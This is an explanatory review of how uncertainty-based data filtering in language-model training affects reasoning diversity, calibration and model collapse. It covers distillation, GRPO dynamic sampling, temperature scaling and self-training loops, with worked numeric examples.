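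The filter also discarded many correct traces. At these accuracies, about 20,000 of the 48,000 traces reached the right answer, and the 10% filter kept about 2,200 of them. About 42% of the discarded traces were correct, only slightly less than the 45% of kept traces that were. Stoisser and colleagues didn't look for unusual reasoning among the correct traces they discarded.

### Improbable but within reach

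Another common way to teach reasoning is distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's solutions. There is a good argument for choosing solutions to which the student assigns high probability. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that a student can't reliably reproduce steps far from its own style, so small deviations accumulate over a long solution until the student reaches a point that its training data didn't cover.

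Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested that approach in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They collected 33 solutions to each of 5,000 maths problems from 11 teacher models, then chose one solution per problem for each of five student models. Qwen-3-14B scored 73.4 when trained on the least surprising solutions and 70.2 when trained on randomly chosen ones. For the other four students, the difference was at most 1.4 points.

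Their own score also uses each token's rank, which is its place when the student orders all possible next tokens by probability:

rank–surprisal ratio = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ loss

A low ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.6 and a rank of 1 has a ratio of about 2, one with a probability of 0.1 and a rank of 2 has a ratio of 0.9, and one with a probability of 0.001 and a rank of 60 has a ratio of 8.7. The ratio therefore favours steps that have a low probability under the student model but still rank near the top. Selecting solutions this way beat random choice by 6.4 to 8.4 points for all five students.

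Training on very surprising solutions gave poor results. The student model, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 42.7 after training on one teacher's traces, on which its average loss was 1.36. It scored 52.0 with traces at an average loss of 0.65, and 47.6 with even more familiar ones at 0.55. A filter that only removes high-perplexity solutions would exclude the traces at 1.36 but wouldn't distinguish useful unfamiliar steps from useless ones.

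### When the best direction depends on the task

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructDiff*, found that fine-tuning changes a model's entropy differently on different kinds of data. Their method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model briefly on a random 10% of the data.
2. For every example, compute the loss and the average next-token entropy under both the base model and the fine-tuned one.
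3. Drop the 10% of examples whose loss rose most and the 10% whose loss fell most.
4. From the rest, keep the examples with the lowest entropy difference, usually a tenth of the original data.

entropy difference = entropy under the base model − entropy under the fine-tuned model

A negative difference means the brief training raised the model's entropy, making it less certain. This happened for about half of the maths examples but almost none of the general instructions or medical questions. The rule therefore picks maths examples on which entropy rose, and general examples on which it fell only a little. Su and colleagues suggest that maths benefits from keeping several solution paths open, while general instructions require settling on a standard way to respond. They didn't measure how varied the solutions were, so this is an interpretation.

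They also tried selecting by the base model's entropy alone. The scores are averages over each field's benchmarks:

| Training data | Maths | General instructions | Medical questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.05 | 4.93 | 53.14 | 43.0 |
| Random subset | 25.80 | 3.81 | 46.76 | 40.8 |
| Lowest entropy | 29.80 | 6.98 | 37.74 | 42.7 |
| Highest entropy | 21.63 | 4.52 | 57.03 | 40.6 |
| InstructDiff | 31.63 | 7.47 | 56.42 | 45.1 |

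The subsets held 10% of the data, or 20% for code. Keeping the lowest-entropy examples worked well in maths but seriously harmed performance in medicine, where keeping the highest-entropy examples gave the best result of all. A developer who tuned an entropy filter on maths and then used it on medical questions would have got much worse results than with a random subset.

But low entropy was also the better choice for general instructions, so the split isn't simply between reasoning and everything else. The maths experiments used a Qwen model and the others a LLaMA model, so some of the difference may come from the model. The reference model also mattered. When a LLaMA model selected the maths examples for a Qwen student, the student scored about 26, compared with 28 to 31 when another Qwen model or the student itself selected them.

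### Problems a model always or never solves

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model writes its own solutions and a program checks the final answers. Here the uncertainty filter usually works on problems, according to how often the model solves them. It follows from the arithmetic of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method in which the model attempts each problem several times and compares the attempts:

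advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. When right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, a problem with two right attempts out of eight gives the right attempts an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the problem produces no gradient except through any extra terms in the loss.

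*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a method called dynamic sampling. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the system discards problems the model always or never solves, drawing new ones until the batch is full. Adding this step as the last of several improvements raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, from 42 to 50. But the benefit may not be general. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling limited accuracy after about 75 steps and required more computation.

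Unlike a perplexity filter, dynamic sampling keeps the problems with the most uncertain outcomes. Discarding a group with no gradient loses nothing at that moment, but it changes the mix of problems in the batch. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts, and be discarded, 85% of the times it is sampled, whereas one that the model solves half the time will almost always be kept. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and gives hard problems more attempts instead.

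Under dynamic sampling, a problem the model fails now can still return later. Permanently removing never-solved problems, either before training or after an early round, is riskier. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes SRPO, a method that removes only the problems a model always solves and keeps the never-solved ones because a later version of the model may solve them.

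### Recovering unsolved problems

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) measured how much would be lost by removing problems that a model always fails. The small model Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on the full set, it still failed all eight attempts at more than 75% of those 147. Keeping the problems in training was therefore not enough to make most of them useful, though some became solvable.

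Few of the 147 problems seem to have been faulty, because a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 136 of them. Giving the small model the first quarter of a DeepSeek-V3.2 solution as a hint raised its chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 2.2% to 34.0%.

Zhu and Han then trained only on the 128 unsolved problems with the shortest text and solutions. Each time a problem came up, they gave the model a random number of the teacher's steps, from none up to a limit. Whenever at least half the model's attempts succeeded when given fewer steps than the limit, they lowered the limit to that number and never raised it.

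| Training | Problems | Average on nine benchmarks | AIME problems solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.8 | 57.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 2,000 | 44.3 | 60.0% |
| Copying the teacher's solutions | 128 | 39.8 | Not reported |
| GRPO with shrinking hints | 128 | 47.3 | 70.0% |

Training on only the problems that a success-rate filter would have thrown out, with hints from a strong teacher, beat ordinary training on the whole set. But no run gave the same hints for ordinary problems, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the hard problems and how much from the teacher. It also covered only maths, one teacher and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

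Easier subproblems can also help a model solve problems it has always failed. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a model that had never solved any of 98 maths problems solved 78 of them at least once after seeing a simpler problem that needed one of the same skills. For programming, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Partial credit soon stopped helping, but using it as a warm-up enabled the model to then learn from programs that passed every test.

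The failed attempts themselves contain some information about which problems are within reach. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, compared failures on problems that a model soon solved with failures on problems that stayed unsolved. They used this ratio:

early uncertainty = (average of exp(entropy) over the first 20% of tokens) / (average over all tokens)

The ratio tended to be higher for problems the model was about to solve. In the dead ends, the model settled on an approach sooner. A filter that preferred confident openings would therefore tend to keep failures from the dead ends and discard failures on problems the model was about to solve. When every attempt at a problem failed, the training method penalized the attempts with high ratios most, because the model could still easily change course there. This raised the share of problems solved within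 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 6.6 on the 2025 AIME, which is only three and two problems out of 30.

### Uncertain steps within a solution

High entropy also marks useful places inside a solution. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy at over a million tokens in maths solutions by Qwen3-8B. Entropy was below 0.01 for about half of the tokens and above 0.672 for only a fifth. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "suppose", "however" and "wait", where the reasoning can branch. Word endings and pieces of formulas had low entropy.

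They then trained models with DAPO but used the gradient from only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy:

| Model | Average on six maths benchmarks, all tokens | Highest-entropy 20% only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 |

For the largest model, the gain was 7.71 points on the 2024 AIME and 11.04 points on the 2025 AIME. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens clearly hurt its performance. An entropy filter that removed the uncertain steps would thus remove most of what a model learns from this kind of training.

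A difference in training may explain why this seems to conflict with the fine-tuning experiment, in which a strong model learned best from the most probable 10% of tokens. In that experiment, the model was copying fixed text, where an improbable token may be an error or someone else's wording. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the tokens itself and the checker determines whether the solution worked. A high-entropy position also doesn't always contain an improbable token.

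### Rewarding improbable proofs

A solution may be improbable because it is wrong, but a reliable checker can rule out that explanation. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The study sampled 32 proofs per theorem from a model and ranked them by probability. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, usually made the most probable correct proofs more probable, but almost never did so for the least probable correct ones. Training can therefore fail to reinforce correct but unusual proofs even when no filter removes them.

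Their remedy reduces the reward for probable proofs:

reward = 1 − 0.25 × (32 − rank) / 32 for a correct proof, and 0 for a wrong one

The new reward gives a correct proof about 0.75 if it is the most probable one and 1 if it is the least probable. During one pass through 9,600 theorems, the untrained model solved 7,707. Ordinary GRPO solved 153 more than the untrained model, and the best version with the new reward solved 358 more than the untrained model. Most of that improvement came from other changes, since a version with the same settings but without the new reward solved 301 more than the untrained model. The reward itself accounts for the remaining 57 theorems. The training set also left out problems that an earlier, very long search had failed to solve.

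*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) likewise gave more credit to rarer correct solutions. Of 90 AIME problems, its model solved eight that ordinary GRPO didn't, and missed four that GRPO solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows that a model can learn through reinforcement learning to solve problems it had never solved in 256 attempts, while losing the ability to solve others. The total number of problems solved can therefore hide which kinds of reasoning have disappeared.

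None of these studies isolates novelty. A long-winded version of a standard proof can rank as unlikely because a proof's probability falls with its length, and a hard problem may need only careful arithmetic. The drop in symbolic problem solving after perplexity filtering may not reflect a loss of unusual reasoning, because the filters also changed the mix of sources. In a direct test, experts would sort correct solutions by method, and researchers would then compare how often a filtered model and its matched random baseline still used the rare methods.

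## Does the filtered model still know when it is unsure?

Filtering can make a model more accurate while making its confidence a worse guide to its mistakes, which matters wherever people use confidence to decide which answers to check. In the earlier three-answer example, dropping the rarest answer made the model overconfident about the most common one. Keeping only the most likely answers has a similar effect in practice. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student model trained only on its teacher's top prediction was not calibrated against the real data. Its confidence in an answer matched how often the teacher predicted that answer rather than how often it was right.

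### The level of confidence and its ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, measures whether the level of confidence is right:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination needs a different measure, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

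Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five of its answers, four of which are right, and 60% confident in the other five, two of which are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Other confidence levels for the same two groups of answers would give these results:

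| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 99% and 95% | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.50 |

The ranking of the answers is the same in the first three rows, so only the ECE changes. In the last row, the model is 60% confident in every answer and gets six of ten right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence no longer helps anyone decide which answers to check.

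Developers often correct the level after training with temperature scaling, which uses a single number T for all questions:

new p(answer) = p(answer)^(1/T) / Σ p(answer′)^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. People usually choose T by minimizing the loss on a labelled validation set.

### Removing wrong labels and removing hard examples

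Dropping high-loss examples can improve or worsen calibration, depending on what the filter removes. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) separated the two cases in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 1,536 sentence pairs from SNLI, after flipping the labels of about 10% of the pairs. Another 15% had their original labels but were difficult, meaning they repeatedly produced unusually large gradients.

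| Training data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.6% | 0.070 |
| Without the flipped labels | 80.4% | 0.032 |
| Without the flipped labels or the difficult pairs | 81.5% | 0.057 |

The flipped labels contradicted the other examples, which had made the model underconfident. Removing them brought its confidence closer to its accuracy, but removing the difficult pairs as well made it overconfident. The share of its predictions made with more than about 93% confidence rose from 23% to over 53%. Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and a model makes most of its mistakes on difficult examples, so without those examples little in the training data discourages high confidence.

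A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the strictest filter and miss the rise in ECE. Some of that rise could come from having less data, because the experiment had no matched random baseline. Some of the difficult pairs were also mislabeled, since SNLI itself contains errors.

A second result makes that explanation less likely. Gollapudi and colleagues also trained on all the original data while capping the influence of any one example on each update. This raised accuracy on SNLI from about 81% to 83%, but it also raised the ECE from 0.021 to more than 0.10. They used a memory-saving method that estimates gradients by slightly changing the model's weights and comparing losses. With ordinary training, the cap improved accuracy much less, and its effect on calibration may differ too.

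### Calibration after pruning images

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, 2022) reports better calibration from a method that removes low-confidence images. Every few epochs, the method drops the images with the lowest recent confidence, taking the same fraction from each class. It also penalises the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and uses focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently.

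| Measure | CIFAR-10, focal loss | CIFAR-10, full method | CIFAR-100, focal loss | CIFAR-100, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 3.37% | 0.59% | 3.25% | 1.74% |
| AUROC | 0.934 | 0.916 | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| Test error | 5.6% | 6.8% | 26.6% | 26.6% |

The comparison changes both the penalty and the pruning, so it doesn't show how much the pruning contributed. But the result is compatible with the SNLI experiment. Focal loss alone left the CIFAR-10 network slightly underconfident, and the full method raised the share of test images with a confidence of at least 95% from 60% to 75%. If pruning raises confidence, it will improve calibration in an underconfident network and worsen it in an overconfident one.

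Keeping the uncertain examples instead doesn't guarantee good calibration. Tata, Gudur and colleagues (2022), in *Can Calibration Improve Sample Prioritization?*, trained image classifiers on all the data for ten epochs and then, in each later epoch, on only the images with the highest entropy. These are their results for CIFAR-100:

| Images used per epoch | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
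| 100% | 77.5% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 73.1% | 10.8% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 71.5% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 69.7% | 14.5% | 1.2% |

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than filtering had raised it, and focal loss also kept the ECE low. The choice of reference model matters too. When a larger, well-calibrated network chose the images, the ECE without mixup was about 9.3% at all three keep rates. On CIFAR-10, filtering hardly changed the ECE, which went from 4.1% to between 4.0% and 5.3%.

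Tata and colleagues don't give the ECE for random subsets, so the rise in ECE on CIFAR-100 may come from training repeatedly on fewer images rather than from choosing uncertain ones. Successive epochs shared many more images under entropy selection than under random selection, so the network saw much less variety than you would expect from the keep rate.

### Training a model to state its confidence

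A filter can also remove the examples that teach a model to express doubt. Cacioli (*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, 2026) tried to train the language model Gemma 3 4B to state a useful confidence with each answer. Before training, the model gave nearly the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554, where 0.5 is chance.

The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. The number of correct answers determined the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, the planned procedure then kept only the questions where the model's most frequent answer was correct, which left 1,107.

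The filter used an answer key, so it wasn't a pure uncertainty filter, but it had a similar effect. The model had got all ten answers right on 963 questions and none right on 729, with only 308 in between. Nearly all the surviving questions therefore had a target of 95%, and the model could fit them well by always stating 95%.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Answers with near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
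| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Trained with the filter | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Trained on all 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

Cacioli registered the filtered experiment in advance. The unfiltered one was exploratory and was added after the first failed. Both used one model and one random seed. In a control, the model trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled between questions, and its AUROC was 0.501, about chance. So the gain came from matching targets to questions, not from practice with the format. The unfiltered set was also larger, but extra questions with a target of 95% would hardly have taught the model when to state 5%.

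This training lowered accuracy by more than 7 percentage points, with or without the filter. It also changed which answers the model gave, so some of the improvement in discrimination may come from answers that were easier to judge.

A model can have information about its mistakes even when its stated confidence is poor. Before any training, the entropy of the first token predicted the model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.701, and a simple classifier that read its internal activations reached 0.805. Cacioli didn't repeat these measurements on the filtered model, so the experiment shows that the filtered model fails to state its uncertainty, but not whether the internal signal got weaker.

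### Training on a model's own answers

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, studied how a model's confidence changes when it trains on its own output. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 questions and then trained for two epochs on its answers, right or wrong. The researchers tested it on 600 other questions, all multiple-choice.

The original model's average confidence was 96%, but only 57% of its answers were right. It could hardly become more overconfident, and any change that made it less confident would lower its expected calibration error (ECE). Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the original model first, with a temperature of about 10.5, and applied the same temperature to the later models. They then measured drift, the average confidence minus accuracy. Positive drift means the model has become overconfident.

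After five rounds, accuracy fell from 57.3% to 56.7% and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, changes that could be due to chance. But the drift was +0.049, and accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers fell from 0.867 to 0.800. A system that gave only those answers and passed the rest to a person would make 20 mistakes per 100 answers it gave, instead of 13. The overall AUROC barely reflects this drop because it weights every pair of right and wrong answers equally.

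Training on one's own answers doesn't have to sharpen a model's confidence. If the answers are exact samples from the model's probabilities, the expected push on its weights is zero:

Σ p(answer) × gradient of log p(answer) = gradient of Σ p(answer) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. A model that gives A 70% and B 30% will on average write 70 As and 30 Bs in 100 samples, which matches its predictions. Chance can shift these proportions either way in a given round, but not systematically towards A.

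The standard loop departed from this ideal in two ways. It sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, which in effect filtered out surprising ones. Whenever one token alone had at least 95%, the model always chose it, and this happened at 73% of steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds. The loop also trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer.

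Over four rounds, the model's average entropy on its own answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117. Training on each answer once prevented most of this fall, and exact sampling prevented a smaller part. With both changes, the entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later, but this result comes from a single run.

Another variant tested a filter directly by keeping the half of each round's answers in which the model was more confident. The baseline trained on a random half for the same number of steps. The drift was +0.046 with the filter and −0.003 with the random half. Entropy also fell faster with the filter, but overall discrimination was almost the same, with AUROCs of 0.725 and 0.721.

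The difference needs replication because the filtered result comes from one seed and the random one from three, whose drifts had a standard deviation of 0.021. Training on all the answers gave about the same drift as the filter, +0.049. Choosing the confident half therefore removed the protection against overconfidence that came from training on fewer answers, but didn't make the model more overconfident than using no filter would have.

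### When a single temperature repairs the damage

Recalibration works well when a filter has shifted all of a model's confidence in the same direction by a similar amount. In most of the variants that Sumit and colleagues tried, the shift was close to uniform. They could correct it without labels by choosing the temperature at which the filtered model's average entropy on the test questions equalled that of the calibrated original. In all but one variant, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE with a temperature fitted on labels. With focal loss, for example, the ECE was 0.147 with the old temperature, 0.094 with the label-free one and 0.091 with the one fitted on labels.

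Matching the old entropy assumes that the model should be about as uncertain as before. That was reasonable here because accuracy had hardly changed. If filtering lowers accuracy by several points, as Cacioli's training did, matching the old entropy would probably leave the model overconfident.

Adjusting the confidence of Cacioli's unfiltered model with a single temperature nearly removes its error, at least on the answers used to choose the temperature. Of the answers to which the model gave 95% confidence, 77.1% were right, and of those to which it gave 5%, 22.3% were right. Dividing the log-odds of each stated confidence by a temperature of 2.4 turns 95% into 77% and 5% into 23%. The filtered model stated almost the same confidence every time. A temperature could lower 95% to about 50%, the model's actual accuracy, but its confidence still wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

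With more than two options, applying a temperature can slightly change how questions rank by confidence, because the new confidence also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. For example, if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 on one question and 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 on another, a temperature of 0.5 changes the top confidences to 0.69 and 0.82, which reverses their order. Such changes were small in the self-training experiment, where recalibration moved the standard loop's AUROC from 0.704 to 0.699.

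A single temperature also fails when the filter affects some questions more than others. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that temperature scaling corrects calibration overall but not within groups. On the earlier question with three answers, a temperature of 1.48 lowers the filtered model's confidence in A from 78% to the correct 70%. But it also lowers a well-founded 95% on a two-option question to 88%, which makes the model too cautious there.

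The correction doesn't bring back the missing answer either. The corrected model gives B 30% instead of 20% and still gives C 0%. The usual ECE measures calibration only for the top answer, so it would be zero for this question even though the model can't produce C, a valid answer that occurs a tenth of the time.

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that even the best possible temperature can fail to correct a model's confidence. The proof covers models that are almost certain of every training label, on data where some inputs could belong to either of two classes. The right prediction for such an input is 50% for each, but a temperature can only spread the model's confidence across all the classes at once. With 1,000 classes, that moves the prediction towards 0.1% each. The error grows with the share of ambiguous inputs.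 A version of mixup avoids the problem because it changes what the model learns between the training examples. The proof doesn't involve filtering, but a filter that removes the less common label from ambiguous inputs would encourage the same kind of certainty.

The labels used to fit the temperature also matter. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small dataset in which one cluster of points belonged to one class 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, but every recorded label was the majority one. They trained a network on these labels and fitted a temperature to them. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the real mixture.

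A developer who filters the validation set with the same rule as the training set risks the same mistake, because the less common answers will be missing from both. The developer has to fit the temperature on unfiltered examples. These needn't be expensive to label, since Tao and colleagues found that one annotator's judgement per example, with no majority vote, worked as well as the full distribution of judgements.

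## What happens when a model filters its own outputs repeatedly?

A filter that runs once removes whatever falls outside its cut, and the loss stops there. When a model trains on its own filtered outputs, the next round starts from a narrower model, and the same rule cuts again. The loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a batch of outputs.
2. A reference model, often the same model, computes an uncertainty score for each output.
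3. The filter keeps some of the outputs and drops the rest.
4. The model trains on what remains, and the loop starts again.

Developers run loops like this to improve a model without paying people to write or label more data.

### A model of people's heights

A normal distribution is about the simplest model that can go through this loop, since it has only a mean and a variance. Suppose it describes people's heights, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. It generates a very large number of heights, the filter keeps the 80% most probable under the model, and the model refits its mean and variance to those.

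The most probable 80% lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. Cutting off both ends of a normal distribution multiplies its variance by

factor = 1 − 2a × φ(a) / k

where a is the distance from the mean to each cut in standard deviations, φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve there, and k is the keep rate. With a at 1.28, φ(a) is 0.176 and the factor is 0.44. After five rounds, about 1.6% of the variance is left, and the standard deviation has fallen from 10 cm to 1.3 cm. At the start, about one generated height in six was above 180 cm. Now 180 cm is nearly eight standard deviations from the mean, so the model will practically never produce it, although no round removed more than a fifth of the outputs.

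| What the filter keeps each round | Variance factor per round | Variance left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable 80% | 0.44 | 1.6% |
| Most probable 95% | 0.76 | 25% |
| Random 80% | 1 | 100% |
| Least probable 80% | 1.24 | 299% |

Even a filter that drops only one output in 20 removes three-quarters of the variance in five rounds. Reversing the filter also causes problems, because the variance triples and the model starts to generate heights that hardly anyone has.

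### Model collapse

Variety shrinks even without a filter when each round has a limited number of outputs. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 outputs, and the model trains on 1,000 of them. The fact has a 37% chance of being missing from that sample. If it is, a model that reproduces its training proportions exactly would never write it again. After five rounds, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 73%.

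This loss of rare content and variety is called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in 2024 with the *Nature* paper "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data". They proved that if a normal distribution is refitted to its own samples each round, its variance eventually goes to zero. Its mean also wanders, so the model may not settle on the right average.

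A model's own perplexity can be a poor warning of this, because it can improve while the model gets worse. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on biographies for five rounds without filtering. Each biography began with 30 tokens from a human-written one, and the model wrote the rest. Perplexity on the training text improved from 16.1 to 10.6 because the text became easier to predict. Over the same rounds, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 32.1%, and one measure of social bias doubled. Repeated training on a single kind of text may explain part of the fall in MMLU.

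### Keep the confident outputs or the surprising ones?

In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping the outputs the model is confident in. They prove that error grows exponentially in a self-training loop without enough real data, and that selecting outputs by internal confidence can keep it bounded even if all the training data is synthetic. The setting is narrower than the title suggests. According to Sumit and colleagues, the method chooses among several candidate answers to each prompt, and the original base model always scores them, not the latest retrained one.

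In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) recommend keeping the outputs that surprise the model. They took 1,000 openings of 64 tokens from human-written documents, had a language model continue each one to 128 tokens, and fine-tuned the model on the results. They did this ten times with each of four models, using Wikipedia articles, BBC news and scientific abstracts.

When Llama2-7B trained on all its own outputs from the three sources combined, the variety of its wording fell by about 7.5%. Its accuracy at picking the sensible ending of a passage fell by about 23% relative to the start. By the fifth round, one prompt about a Bulgarian church produced almost nothing but "The church is a" repeated.

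Even without a filter, this loop favoured probable text, because the model sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and chose only from the most likely tokens at each step. Sampling a normal distribution at that temperature multiplies its variance by 0.6, so five rounds would leave only 8% of the original variance.

Gambetta and colleagues then drew the training documents from a pool of human-written text and everything the models had written so far. Fine-tuning on the least surprising documents made collapse worse, whereas using the 1,000 most surprising ones reduced it and worked about as well as using human text alone, or better on some measures. Selecting documents this way didn't require knowing which ones people had written.

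Both results can be right, partly because the two groups mean different things by collapse. Fu and colleagues mean a progressive decline in performance, while Gambetta and colleagues mainly measure how far the model's probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. In the earlier example with three answers, a model that samples A, B and C at 70%, 20% and 10% matches a randomly chosen recorded answer 54% of the time. If it keeps only its most confident answer, it matches 70% of the time but never gives B or C.

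The pools also differ. Text that a model wrote at a low temperature is usually easy for it to predict, so choosing the most surprising documents from a mixed pool probably picks out human writing. The mixed pool started with 15,000 human documents and gained only about 1,000 synthetic ones per round. If every document is synthetic, the most surprising ones may be those with the most mistakes.

The fixed scorer also matters. If the filter for heights always keeps values between 157 and 183 cm, the limits that the original model set in the first round, the first cut still leaves 44% of the variance. The second removes only the few heights that still fall outside those limits, and after five rounds 23% of the variance is left instead of 1.6%. This works only if the threshold is fixed too, because a filter that keeps the most probable 80% under the original model tightens its limits every round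 as the outputs move closer together. The example shows how a fixed scorer can help, but it isn't a version of the proof, which concerns choices among candidate answers.

Sumit and colleagues saw overconfidence when the latest model filtered its own answers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because confidence can drift in such a loop without the error rate growing.

### A loop without human text

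If the surprise filter works by finding human text, it should help much less in a closed loop. Mitchell tested something close to this over six rounds with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each round the model wrote 80 documents, and 40 of them became its next training set. One version of the loop chose the 40 at random. Another kept those with the highest average next-token entropy under the model, which usually gives a similar ranking to Gambetta and colleagues' measure of surprise. A third used a score computed from the text alone:

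entropy rate = n × log₂ n / Σ Λᵢ

Here n is the number of words, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word i that hasn't appeared earlier in the document. In "the old church and the old mill burned", the second "the" has a Λ of 3, because "the old" has appeared before but "the old mill" hasn't. The second "old" has a Λ of 2, and every other word has 1. The total is 11, so the score is 8 × 3 / 11, or 2.18 bits per word. Eight different words would score 3. Repeated phrases lower the score. The calculation doesn't use a language model.

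These were the changes after six rounds, compared with random selection:

| Measure of the model's writing | Kept by the model's entropy | Kept by the text-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct three-word sequences | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | −3% | −19% |

None of the changes in the entropy column was statistically significant, but every change in the text-only score was. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

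The entropy filter failed because its scores became almost identical after one round of training. Their standard deviation fell from 2.17 bits among the first documents to 0.13. Most of the initial spread arose because the model was more familiar with some topics than others. Once it was gone, choosing the top half was close to choosing at random. Mitchell also computed a direct version of the surprise score, and its spread shrank about tenfold. An uncertainty filter can therefore lose its signal early in the loop, when filtering starts to be needed.

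The comparison somewhat favours the text-only score, because that score penalizes repeated phrases and the tests count them. But this doesn't fully explain the result, since a filter that dropped the documents with the most repeated four-word sequences gave no gain. Choosing the documents that compressed least gave 17% more distinct three-word sequences. Another language model rated the writing slightly higher for following instructions and about the same for coherence, so the extra variety didn't come from nonsense.

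The text-only filter slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The documents it selected at the start averaged 3.98 bits per word, and those the model wrote after six rounds averaged 1.43, compared with 0.79 under random selection. The filter didn't protect other abilities either. Accuracy at choosing sensible endings fell from 73% to about 65% with every method, and scores on general knowledge and school mathematics were the same for all three methods.

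### Does keeping the old data help?

Instead of replacing the training data each round, a developer can add the new outputs to everything collected before. Without selection, this largely prevents collapse in the normal-distribution model. If each round adds n samples, the expected variance settles at this fraction of the original:

fraction kept = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 100 samples per round, that is 98%, however many rounds follow.

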